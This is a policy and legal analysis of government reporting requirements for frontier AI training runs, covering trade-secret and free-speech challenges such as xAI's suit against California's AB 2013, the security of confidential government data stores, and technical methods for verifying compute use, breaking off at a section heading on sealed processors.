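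A dataset summary is something like a list of cigarette ingredients, but AB 2013 requires less detail than the Massachusetts law did. A company may give the size of its datasets in broad ranges, and the listed topics do not include each source's share of the training data. A law requiring a ranked list of sources with their proportions would be much closer to the one Philip Morris defeated.

Musser suggests two ways to protect disclosure laws against constitutional challenges. The government could offer arbitration, so that a company with a valid claim gets paid and the statute stays in force. This has few drawbacks. The government could also avoid promising secrecy for information it may later want to publish, though Musser notes that scholars disagree about whether this would defeat a takings claim. For training notifications, omitting the promise would be a mistake, because the government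 has little reason to publish a future run's dates and a firm promise of secrecy makes companies more willing to report candidly.

### When is a report compelled speech?

A company can object to being made to speak even if the information is not a trade secret. Courts apply three main tests. The easiest for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. It lets the government require disclosure of purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. The middle test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), applies to commercial speech more generally. The government must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance it without going further than necessary. The hardest test is strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. It usually applies when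 the government dictates the content of non-commercial speech, and it requires a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to that interest.

It is less clear which test applies to reports that companies send to the government. The fullest recent discussion is in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and other western states. When the price of an expensive drug rises by 10% or more in a year, Oregon requires its maker to report costs, profits and the reasons for the increase. The state publishes most of what it receives, but may release trade secrets only if the public interest requires it. By December 2023, companies had made more than 10,500 trade secret claims, and Oregon had not published any of the information covered by those claims.

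The judges distinguished rules that require reports to a government agency from rules that make a company address the public directly. They thought courts should not presume strict scrutiny for the first kind of rule unless it forces a company to make a political or ideological statement. They cited a 2011 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., about investment managers who had to report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter. That court required little more than a rational reason for the rule, but it considered only the reports to the SEC and did not rule on publication.

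A quarterly AI report is similar. The size of a run, its dates and the number of chips are facts, and reporting them does not commit the company to a political view. Test results are facts too, even when they are embarrassing. A court in Washington would probably have little difficulty upholding the duty to report them.

In California the outcome is a little less certain. Two earlier Ninth Circuit decisions applied strict scrutiny to laws requiring reports, one on material that might harm children online and the other on how social media companies treat categories such as hate speech. The *Stolfi* judges said both cases were about contested opinions, but did not decide whether the second required courts to presume strict scrutiny for all reports that are not commercial speech. They upheld Oregon's law because its reports were commercial speech that helped buyers of drugs already on the market.

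A confidential notice about an unreleased model does not help any buyer, so if courts presumed strict scrutiny, the notice might have to meet a harder test than a public summary of the same facts. That would be odd, since the notice interferes less with the company's speech. The Ninth Circuit worried about similar results for tax forms that charities must file, which is a good reason to think judges would avoid this one. If the government still had to meet strict scrutiny, it could cite national security, and would have its best chance if it asked only for a few necessary facts.

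A requirement to report opinions is more open to constitutional challenge than a requirement to report facts. If Commerce asked a company whether its new model was likely to harm democracy, the company could object that it was being made to take a position on a political controversy. That objection would largely disappear if Commerce asked how often, in tests, the model had given working instructions for a cyberattack.

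A disclosure requirement can violate the First Amendment even if the government keeps the information confidential. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state their major donors' names in confidence, because the rule burdened freedom of association and was not tailored closely enough to the state's needs. That ruling could matter if the government demanded a cloud provider's customer lists and those lists included political groups, but it has little bearing on a requirement to report how many chips a company uses.

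Who publishes the information also matters more for a speech claim than for a property claim. In *Riley* (1988), the Supreme Court suggested that a state could publish the financial forms that professional fundraisers filed instead of making them recite the figures to donors. If the government publishes a company's disclosures, the company doesn't have to deliver the message itself, but competitors can still read any trade secrets they contain.

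### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI (now SpaceXAI) made both objections when it sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint, which called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company claimed that the law took its property without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague to follow. The next day it published a brief summary that, it said, revealed no trade secrets.

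Two competitors had already complied without revealing much. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic described broad categories, such as public web data, data from partners and synthetic data, but did not name specific datasets. California had not said how much detail it expected. If summaries like these are enough, the law threatens few secrets, but the public also learns very little.

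On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continued. He accepted that xAI faced a real risk of enforcement and that details of datasets could be trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But xAI had mostly described AI companies in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, so the judge could not tell which secrets the law would expose. A company therefore has to describe a secret well enough to defend it, which risks revealing it. Courts commonly let parties file such details under seal to avoid this.

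On the speech claim, the judge treated AB 2013 as a rule about speaking directly to the public. He thought the required disclosure was probably commercial speech because it helps people choose between AI products, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. He doubted that a summary would be useless to every consumer. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim once both sides had produced more evidence, but that was not enough to block the law in the meantime. The vagueness claim failed at this stage because the law's list of twelve topics, though not exhaustive, gave companies reasonable guidance.

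The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) outlines the briefs. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, and argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. California replies that the required summaries are factual product information, that they help people see where a model's biases and limitations come from, and that xAI has still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation, supports a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products.

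At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so it may not settle the constitutional questions.

Julius Hattingh, who criticises SB 53's redaction rules, is more sympathetic to California here. In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), written for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, he doubts that a high-level summary would reveal a protected secret. If xAI had invented a better rule for filtering data, for example, it could disclose that it filters its data without giving the rule. He therefore expects the claim of a *per se* taking to fail. To his knowledge, no company has won such a claim over trade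 secrets, though one judge accepted it in the tobacco case.

Hattingh takes the *Penn Central* claim more seriously but still thinks California has good answers. Summaries could help researchers spot biases, outdated information, or overlap between training data and test questions. He also thinks xAI could not reasonably have expected a new industry to stay unregulated. This last argument is weaker than he suggests, because a company can expect regulation in general without expecting a state to publish a particular secret, especially when state and federal law already protect trade secrets. California also applies AB 2013 to models released since January 2022, and Hattingh accepts that a company cannot now avoid disclosure by staying out of the market in those years.

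He concedes to xAI that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need for information. If xAI won because publication went further than necessary, California could collect the same facts in confidence instead, so the ruling would be a poor precedent against training notifications. A victory for California would not do much to support them either, because it would rest largely on the value of the summaries to consumers.

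Unlike the other objections, a vagueness objection applies even if the government keeps a company's answers confidential, because the company can still be punished for failing to answer an unclear question. The Commerce Department's abandoned rule had one open-ended topic, but the Bureau of Industry and Security would have sent specific questions before a company had to respond, which would have removed much of the vagueness.

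The Oregon drug case could have wider effects than xAI's. The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to hear it (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). They want the Court to consider which speech test applies to reporting requirements, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. xAI supported them in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). In June the Court asked the federal government for its views (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). A broad ruling for the drug makers could make requirements for confidential AI reports harder to defend, but the Court could limit its ruling to reports that the government publishes.

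### From business records to continuous monitoring

The Fourth Amendment restricts what information the government can collect, even if the government never publishes it. For ordinary business records, the restriction is mild. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission require salt companies to file reports on how they were complying with an order. An agency may demand such information without a warrant or evidence of wrongdoing if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

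A company should also have a chance to object before it is punished. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be arrested before having a chance to ask a neutral person, such as a judge, to review the demand. A quarterly AI reporting requirement could easily meet this standard, because the company would have weeks to answer and the law could let it challenge a question in court before any penalty applied.

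Continuous compute monitoring is harder to justify. Suppose a law made every owner of a large cluster send officials a live record of how busy its chips were. Officials could use the record to see when a run crossed 10^26 operations, but a single running total would be enough for that. The live record would also reveal breakdowns, failed experiments and working patterns, and the company could argue that most of this was irrelevant to the threshold. If officials installed their own device on its machines, the company could also argue that they had physically intruded on its property.

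Courts have reached different results in other industries. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a rule requiring truckers to use electronic devices that record their driving hours. In 2023 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down a rule requiring charter fishing boats to carry devices that reported their location around the clock. It decided that Congress had not authorised the rule, and also saw serious Fourth Amendment problems with it.

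The truckers lost partly because trucking is a *closely regulated* industry, in which businesses can expect inspections without a warrant. The Supreme Court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. Lower courts have added others, but AI development has no comparable history of inspection. A monitoring law would be easier to defend in court if it limited what officials could collect and let companies ask a judge to review officials' demands.

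Cloud customers have less protection. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment claim over the bank's records of their accounts. It made an exception in 2018 for months of phone location data, because that data reveals so much about a person's life. A cloud provider's billing records for the chips a company rents look more like bank records. The provider can still object on its own behalf. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required home-rental platforms to hand over data on all their hosts every month, whether or not the city suspected them of anything. A demand for every cloud customer's usage data would face the same objection. It would be easier to defend if it covered only accounts renting thousands of advanced chips.

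In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that required banks to report large cash transactions to the government. Two of the justices who voted to uphold the rules warned that a significant extension would raise difficult constitutional questions. Reports on individual training runs above a high threshold resemble the rules the Court upheld, but a permanent feed covering all computation is more like the extension those two justices warned about.

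### Did the Defense Production Act authorise the reports?

A company might also have refused to answer Commerce's questions, arguing that Congress never gave the department the power to ask them. This argument is statutory, not constitutional, but it matters under *Morton Salt* because an agency has to act within its authority.

Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for administering it, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Critics such as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation can argue that these studies measure what industry can produce, whereas Commerce wanted regular reports on the safety of commercial products, with no end date. They can also cite the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims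 a power of great economic and political importance. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

Commerce has a good reply based on the statute's text. The president may collect information "by regulation" and require reports, which suggests that Congress intended more than one-off studies. The word "includes" presents industry studies as only one use of the power. The armed forces may also depend on commercial models, so the reliability and security of those models affect what industry can supply. The major questions argument is weaker still, because the rule would not have stopped anyone from training a model and would have applied to at most about 15 companies.

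Commerce's position was therefore probably sound for questions about planned runs, computing clusters and protection against theft. It was less secure for broad safety questions only loosely connected to defence. No court decided the matter before President Trump revoked the order behind the rule. If another president used the Act the same way, companies could raise the argument again, but Congress could remove it by passing a law that clearly authorised the reports.

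## How safe is the information once a government holds it?

If a reporting duty survives the constitutional objections, companies must give officials their information and rely on them to protect it. Secrecy laws such as section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act set penalties for officials who leak a report, but they do not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. They also do little about officials who have a stake in a competitor or agencies that use the report for a new purpose.

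### The 2024 breach of chemical security files

In January 2024 someone broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a system belonging to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, that held thousands of companies' security plans. Since 2007 a federal programme had required chemical plants that terrorists might target to report what they stored and how they guarded it, and the plants filed these reports through the tool. By 2023 the programme classed about 3,200 plants as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The programme's rules protected the files from public disclosure and allowed only people certified by CISA to open them.

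CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* describes how an intruder exploited flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that lets staff reach a network remotely, and installed a *webshell*, a program that accepts commands over the web. The intruder used it several times over two days. CISA learned of the problem from a security researcher and one of its suppliers. Letters published by Senator Grassley (2025) show that on 19 January, a few days before the break-in, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product. CISA says it complied quickly with its own order.

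The files at risk described each plant's chemicals and how it stored them, its fences, alarms and computer security, and the weak points in its defences. The system also held the names and birth dates of 506,191 people whom plants had submitted for terrorist watchlist checks. A detailed report from a frontier developer could contain similar information, including how the company stores and protects its model weights, where its security is weak, and which engineers can access the weights.

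CISA found no evidence that the intruder got beyond the Ivanti device, reached the encryption keys or copied any data, including security plans. But the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that the system was "antiquated" and gave investigators little visibility, so CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". The personal data was encrypted. Copies of the keys were stored in the same environment, but CISA said the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder.

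CISA took the system offline, isolated it from the rest of the network and offered 18 months of identity protection to the people whose details were at risk. It also shut down a second compromised system, the CISA Gateway, which it had used to share some of the chemical data with federal, state and local officials. Both systems ran on technology already due for replacement, according to Government Executive's *CISA targeted through Ivanti VPN vulnerabilities, reports say* (2024). A spokesperson told The Record that the agency was continuing to modernise (*CISA forced to take two systems offline last month after Ivanti compromise*). Most of these steps were emergency measures, and CISA's notice does not describe a new way of storing such files.

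Two failures seem avoidable. The files were still on a system that intruders could reach from the internet, even though Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, six months before the break-in. Companies also waited a long time for details. The department notified Congress on 29 March, and CISA held its first webinar for affected companies on 24 June, five months after the intrusion.

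A notification that contains no security plan could still attract thieves, because information can be valuable even if it will soon be public. In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and read companies' earnings announcements before publication. The SEC alleged in 2019 that traders had used 157 of these announcements to make at least $4.1 million. Traders could also profit from knowing the date of a major model launch in advance.

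### Why one store is a richer target

A government system that holds many developers' security plans could be a better target for theft than any one developer's system, even if it is somewhat harder to break into. Suppose ten developers each have a security plan worth $2 million to a thief, and breaking into any well-defended system costs the thief $5 million. Stealing one plan would lose money. If a government keeps all ten plans in one system, the same $5 million gets the thief $20 million worth of plans.

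The plans are also more useful to a thief together than separately. A thief who can compare them can pick out the developer with the weakest defences, or notice that six of the ten rely on the same supplier and attack the supplier instead. A foreign state with dates and compute totals for every company could see which developer was about to pull ahead and when its new weights would be worth stealing, which it couldn't learn from any single report.

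Some proposals to make developers more secure would give the government sensitive information about their security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which high-risk developers submit security plans, incident reports and quarterly risk reports to a new institute in the Commerce Department. The government would also test developers' defences by trying to break in. Mitch and colleagues rate this as the most secure of their four options, and it may well be, since inspectors would find weaknesses that companies had missed. But the institute could end up with a list of every leading developer's unrepaired flaws. The institute could avoid much of that danger by recording only whether a company had met each standard and leaving the plans and test results at the company.

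### Officials with a stake in a competitor

Officials can misuse confidential information that they are allowed to read. In 2004 Darleen Druyun, a former senior Air Force procurement official, admitted giving Boeing another aircraft maker's pricing data. She had left the Air Force for a job at Boeing, and she served nine months in prison for negotiating that job while she still oversaw the company's contracts. Officials can also use confidential information to trade shares. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the US drug regulator, used confidential files on drug applications to trade shares in the companies that had submitted them. He gained about $3.7 million and was sentenced in 2012 to five years in prison.

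Both cases ended in convictions, so the law can punish this kind of misuse, but it is less effective at preventing it. A federal criminal statute forbids officials to take part in matters that affect their own financial interests, but the government can waive the rule. David Sacks, a technology investor, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 under such waivers. Critics objected that he could shape policies that affected his investments, and he denied any conflict. Their objection is not evidence that he read or passed on a competitor's secrets.

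The question of access arose more directly in early 2025, when Elon Musk led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort while owning xAI, SpaceX and the social network X. His team entered the systems of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which holds confidential files on payment companies, while X was planning its own payment service. Democratic lawmakers warned that Musk could learn his competitors' secrets, but they did not identify any secret that had reached X. An employee of the federal labour board, which handles complaints against Musk's companies, separately alleged that a large amount of data had left its case system after the team arrived. The board disputed this.

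These episodes justify a stricter rule for reports on training runs, even though they do not show that anyone leaked such a report. An official who owns shares in one developer, or is negotiating a job there, should not read another developer's notification, and no waiver should be available. A ban on everyone with industry experience would be harder to defend, because a competitor's former employee may be the best person to judge whether a test result is alarming, and the ban would deprive the government of much of its expertise.

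### Using a report for another purpose

A report can also harm a company if officials use it for a purpose the company did not expect. The clearest recent American example involves individual taxpayers. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration officials information on about 47,000 taxpayers, despite a law that strictly limits such sharing. The officials wanted to use addresses supplied for tax purposes to find people they could deport. A federal judge blocked the practice that November, finding it probably unlawful.

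AI companies have reason to worry about something similar, because the government regulates them, buys from them and sometimes quarrels with them. In early 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. The dispute shows why a developer might not want a department it is quarreling with to have its training plans, although this dispute was about terms of use that both sides had discussed openly and did not involve officials misusing a confidential report.

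The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic is harder to classify because the government has not published its reasons. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials relied on anything the company had shared in confidence during pre-launch testing. Even if they did, the purpose of the testing was arguably to let officials act on the dangers it found. In both disputes, the fear that officials will use a company's own information against it is reasonable, but neither shows that they did.

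### How two older regimes handle secrets

Governments have collected valuable secrets from industry for decades. Investment advisers file Form PF, a confidential report on hedge funds and other private funds, with the SEC. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, requires states to declare their chemical plants' activities and to admit international inspectors. The two regimes place different limits on the information.

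| | Form PF | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Topics listed in the statute, plus others the SEC considers necessary | The minimum needed to check compliance |
| Access | Authorised staff who need the data for their work | Staff who need to know, after 30 days' notice to the state concerned |
| Onward sharing | Other regulators, which must keep it equally secret | Other member states, which must keep it equally secret |
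| Publication | Combined figures, usually at least six months old | General information approved by member states, or anything the state concerned agrees to release |

#### Form PF

The statute behind Form PF, *Reports by investment advisers* in the U.S. Code, is better drafted than section 705(d) in two ways. It expressly exempts the reports from FOIA, and it requires any agency that receives one from the SEC to protect it to the same standard as the SEC. Congress can see the reports only if it agrees to keep them confidential. The main weakness is that any federal agency can ask for a report for purposes within its own jurisdiction, and those purposes could be broad.

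Advisers file Form PF through a dedicated electronic system, which an industry-funded regulator runs for the SEC. The SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026) describes a committee that oversees access to the data and written agreements with other regulators on how they may use it. Before publishing statistics, staff round any figures that might expose one adviser or replace them with asterisks. This works fairly well with about 4,000 advisers, but a government publishing statistics on at most 15 frontier developers might have to replace most of a table with asterisks.

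SEC staff also use Form PF to decide which advisers to examine, and some of these reviews have led to enforcement investigations. This is lawful because the statute lets the SEC collect the data to protect investors as well as to assess risks to the financial system. Advisers know about this use because the SEC must report to Congress every year on how it has used the data. Still, they have to assume that what they report on the form may be used as evidence against them.

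The system has operated since 2012, but its security is open to question. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2025 Independent Evaluation* (2026) rated the agency's information security as not effective, one level below the required standard on a five-level scale. The evaluation covered the whole agency, not Form PF specifically. Testers sent a fake email to 993 employees, of whom nine entered their usernames and passwords and only 71 reported the message. However, the SEC's filter had blocked the email until the agency let it through for the test, and the testers found no way into the agency's systems from the internet.

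The test also shows why the number of readers matters. If each person has a 0.9% chance of giving away a password, the chance that at least one of 50 readers does so is

1 − (1 − 9/993)^50 ≈ 37%.

With five readers it is about 4%. A stolen password may not be enough to open a well-protected file, and staff who handle secrets may be more careful than average, but cutting the number of readers is still one of the cheapest precautions.

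The dispute over Form PF is now mainly about how much to collect. The SEC adopted more detailed questions in 2024, despite industry objections about the security of data on trading strategies. In the SEC's *Statement on Form PF*, a commissioner asked what the agency was doing to protect investors as the data became more detailed, but did not report a leak. Senators Warren and Reed (2025) warned instead that weakening the form could deprive the SEC of information it needs.

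The agencies have since postponed the new questions until 1 July 2027 while they consider removing some of them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026). *The SEC and CFTC Pushed Amended Form PF Compliance to July 1* (2026) reports that this is the fourth postponement and that one proposal would raise the filing threshold from $150 million in assets to $1 billion. The core of the form has lasted, but the agencies have struggled to expand it. A government that starts with a short training notification and keeps adding questions could meet the same resistance.

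#### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has to protect secrets from an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose staff come from rival states. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets inspectors request only what they need and bars them from recording anything they happen to see that has no bearing on compliance. Their reports may contain only relevant facts. Plans and photographs needed for inspecting a plant can be kept locked up there, so the OPCW doesn't have to build a central collection of them.

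A state can point out equipment or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to an inspection. When another state alleges a violation and demands a *challenge inspection*, the Convention allows *managed access*. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for a banned chemical or its traces. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

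OPCW staff remain bound to secrecy after they leave, and they sign agreements that run for another five years. If someone breaks the rules, the OPCW's head must investigate, can discipline the person, and in serious cases can lift the immunity that protects international officials from prosecution. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company harmed by one could not recover its losses from the organisation.

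The OPCW has applied the rules on routine inspections thousands of times at chemical plants. Managed access during a challenge inspection is much less tested. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether the procedure would satisfy an accuser who believed the host was hiding something.

The Convention's rules also did not stop spies from targeting the OPCW. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near its headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in their car for breaking into its wireless network. The Dutch stopped the attempt and expelled the officers. The organisation now has a secure electronic channel for registered users, but states may use their existing arrangements instead (OPCW, 2025). A year later, the organisation was still promoting the channel's benefits and planned to distribute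 more official documents through it (OPCW, 2026).

### What would carry over to training notifications

The easiest safeguard to copy is Form PF's rule that data stays confidential when agencies share it. Congress could exempt notifications from FOIA and bind every agency that receives one to the same duty of confidentiality, with the same penalties, which would fill the gaps in section 705(d). It should narrow the sharing rule, though, so that an agency could receive the dates only if it needs them for work such as reserving testers or preparing cyber defences.

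A secure portal would also work for AI monitoring, and it would address the trade associations' objection to sending notifications by email. The OPCW's experience suggests making the portal compulsory. Only a few people in government would need access, and the government could tell companies their names once a year so that a company could object to anyone with ties to a competitor. Thirty days' notice before anyone new gains access would work for planned appointments, but emergencies would need an exception.

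The Convention's practice of leaving documents at the plant suits security plans and test records better than notifications, because officials need their own record of the dates. The Convention also tells the OPCW to store information, where it can, in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Hiding an AI company's identity in the same way would achieve little, because a reader who saw a start date and a compute total could often guess which of 15 developers had reported them.

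Neither older regime fully addresses what went wrong at CISA, where files stayed online after the programme had ended. A notification law should therefore set a date for deleting each notification, such as one year after the model's release, and require earlier deletion if the programme lapses. It should also make the government warn companies within days of a suspected breach, before it knows whether anyone copied their files. Some warnings would be false alarms, but that is worth accepting to give companies a chance to change their security plans in time. Protection also depends on having enough staff. By GAO's count, the number of active CISA employees working on chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in fiscal year 2025, and a law that relies on careful officials can't prevent cuts like that.

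Limits on how officials use notifications are the hardest to write. A complete ban on using them in enforcement would let a company protect itself by reporting its own violation, and would force officials to ignore evidence of a serious danger. With no limit, a notification could become evidence in a contract dispute or an export-control case, and companies would disclose as little as the law allowed. The best rule is probably to let officials use notifications to prepare for a model, enforce the reporting duty and respond to serious threats to safety. For any other purpose, they would have to justify the use in writing and tell the company beforehand, so it could ask a judge to review the decision.

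## Can a training run be checked without revealing its contents?

Technical methods could let officials confirm a statement about a training run, such as how many operations it used, without reading the code, the data or the weights. This could reduce how much information a government needs to hold and then protect with rules on storage and use. The table lists four methods in order of how much the checker sees, from a continuous record of the machines down to the answer to a single question.

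| Method | What the checker learns | What stays hidden | What both sides must trust | Largest training test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Whether chips are training a model, and when | Code, data and weights | The readings | Eight chips |
| Logged snapshots | Whether sampled chips worked on declared runs that followed the rules | Code, data and weights, which only a shared computer reads | The logging software, the list of chips and the shared computer | 2 billion parameters, for a related method |
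| Confidential computing | Which program ran and what it reported | Data and weights | The chip's maker and its physical security | About 43 billion parameters on eight chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether one precise statement is true | The data behind the statement | The mathematics and the software | 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning only |

### Reading the machines

*Telemetry* is data that machines record about their own operation, such as temperature and power use. Training can be distinguished from running a model in this data. Training adds a backward pass, so it takes about three times as much computation and energy per token. Chips that share a large training run also exchange data in different patterns from chips that serve users.

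In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well a program could detect training from nine readings per chip, taken once a second. The readings cover power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, how busy the chip is, and how much data enters and leaves it. Nvidia's chips already provide them without slowing down, and none contains code, data or weights. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 ran a finished one, and 185 did something else, such as mining cryptocurrency, rendering video or simulating physics.

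The program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings at a time. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Its accuracy was only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised training, which used methods that were new to the program.

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the program would wrongly flag about 88 of the 2,880 half-minute samples produced each day by a chip that only serves users. A monitor looking for frontier runs could ignore most of these because they would be scattered, whereas a frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But it could not ignore the false alarms if the program mistook some legitimate kind of work for training every time. Still, any measured rate is progress. Two months earlier, Ansari (2026) had noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting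 training from power use.

The tests used at most eight chips at once, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud provider monitoring a customer can rely on them because the customer does not control the underlying machine. But a developer that owns its data centre could falsify them, so a regulator would need chips that protect and sign their own readings, and a way to confirm that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari assume these protections but did not build them.

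Even with perfect readings, a monitor can work out that a cluster performed about 10^26 operations, but not whether that was one run or four smaller ones, each well below an American-style threshold. The data centre could keep the readings and send officials only a daily total of training time, which would avoid giving them a live record. A cloud provider could protect other customers' privacy by limiting the monitoring to its largest accounts.

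### Fingerprints from sampled chips

Telemetry can show that chips trained something. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find out what they trained without the developer handing over its files. The design relies on *hashes*, short strings of characters that a program computes from files of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore hand over a hash today, keep the file secret, and prove later that it has not altered the file.

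The proposal has five steps:

1. Control software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory at random moments, perhaps once every ten days. The developer keeps the copy. The chip stores the fingerprint where only the control software can write, or sends it to a server that the checker trusts.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which records the data in the order the model saw it, the settings of the run, and full copies of the weights at intervals. The checker receives only fingerprints of the transcript.
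3. The checker picks chips at random from a registry of who owns them. Inspectors confirm the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints, either in the data centre or at a neutral site.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer identifies the run that produced it and loads the real transcript into a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
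5. The cluster confirms that the files match their fingerprints, repeats a few stretches of the training, and compares the results with the recorded weights. It then tests the run against the rules, for example by adding up its compute. The checker learns only whether the run passed.

The repeated stretches never match the originals exactly, because chips introduce tiny random differences, so the comparison has to allow a small margin.

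#### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that 1% of a country's chips took part in a run that nobody declared. Each chip drawn at random has a 99% chance of having had no part in it, so the chance that 300 inspections all miss is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

and the inspectors find at least one participating chip with a probability of about 95%. The total number of chips hardly matters. Three hundred inspections are enough for 100,000 chips or ten million, as long as 1% took part. If only 0.1% took part, the inspectors would need to examine about 3,000.

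Whether 1% is a realistic share depends on who owns the chips. About 32,500 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is 1% of a national stock of 3.25 million, but almost a third of a company's 100,000. Eight inspections of the company's chips would find the run with about 96% probability. For a worldwide search, Shavit estimated that finding a run of 10^25 operations among ten million chips, within 30 days of its end and with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

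The calculation assumes that nobody can predict or influence the draw, and that every participating chip has a usable fingerprint. Some chips may not have one. If chips record a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that trains for 30 days has a 5% chance of recording none, which lowers the 95% to about 94%. A snapshot taken before the run crossed the threshold also can't prove that the run crossed it, since the developer could have stopped there, so Shavit's guarantees cover runs that reach twice the threshold.

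The calculation also assumes a complete registry, since inspectors can't select an unlisted chip. This assumption is the most likely to fail. Shavit would build the registry by tracking chips from the few factories able to make them, but companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to locate some of them.

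#### What sampling protects

Sampling limits how much the checker sees. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, inspecting 300 leaves 99.7% untouched, and inspectors read only fingerprints from those 300. The developer's exposure is still larger than these figures suggest, because inspectors cannot tell from a fingerprint whether it came from a frontier run or a small experiment, so the developer has to produce a transcript for every sampled chip. The trusted cluster also temporarily holds complete weights and training data, which would make it an obvious target for spies. As with managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the checker has to accept restricted access as sufficient.

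The main unsolved problem is how to recognise a false transcript. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and researchers have found ways to fool partial checks that others proposed. Shavit left a provably secure method to future work, and in 2026 Ansari still rated the approach as needing research and development.

Keeping a record of a training run now takes little extra time and memory, at least for small models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that signs fingerprints of the weights and data at every training step and repeats a random sample of steps. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and at 2 billion, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The fast version depends on the trainer being unable to copy or alter a piece of scrambled software running on the trainer's own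 machine, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is a company determined to hide something.

*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking published research, randomly chooses which segments of training to repeat. The random numbers do not exist until the scientist has handed over the fingerprints, so nobody can prepare for particular checks. But the person who repeats the training has the data, and a frontier developer would not accept that outside a trusted cluster.

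### Sealed processors

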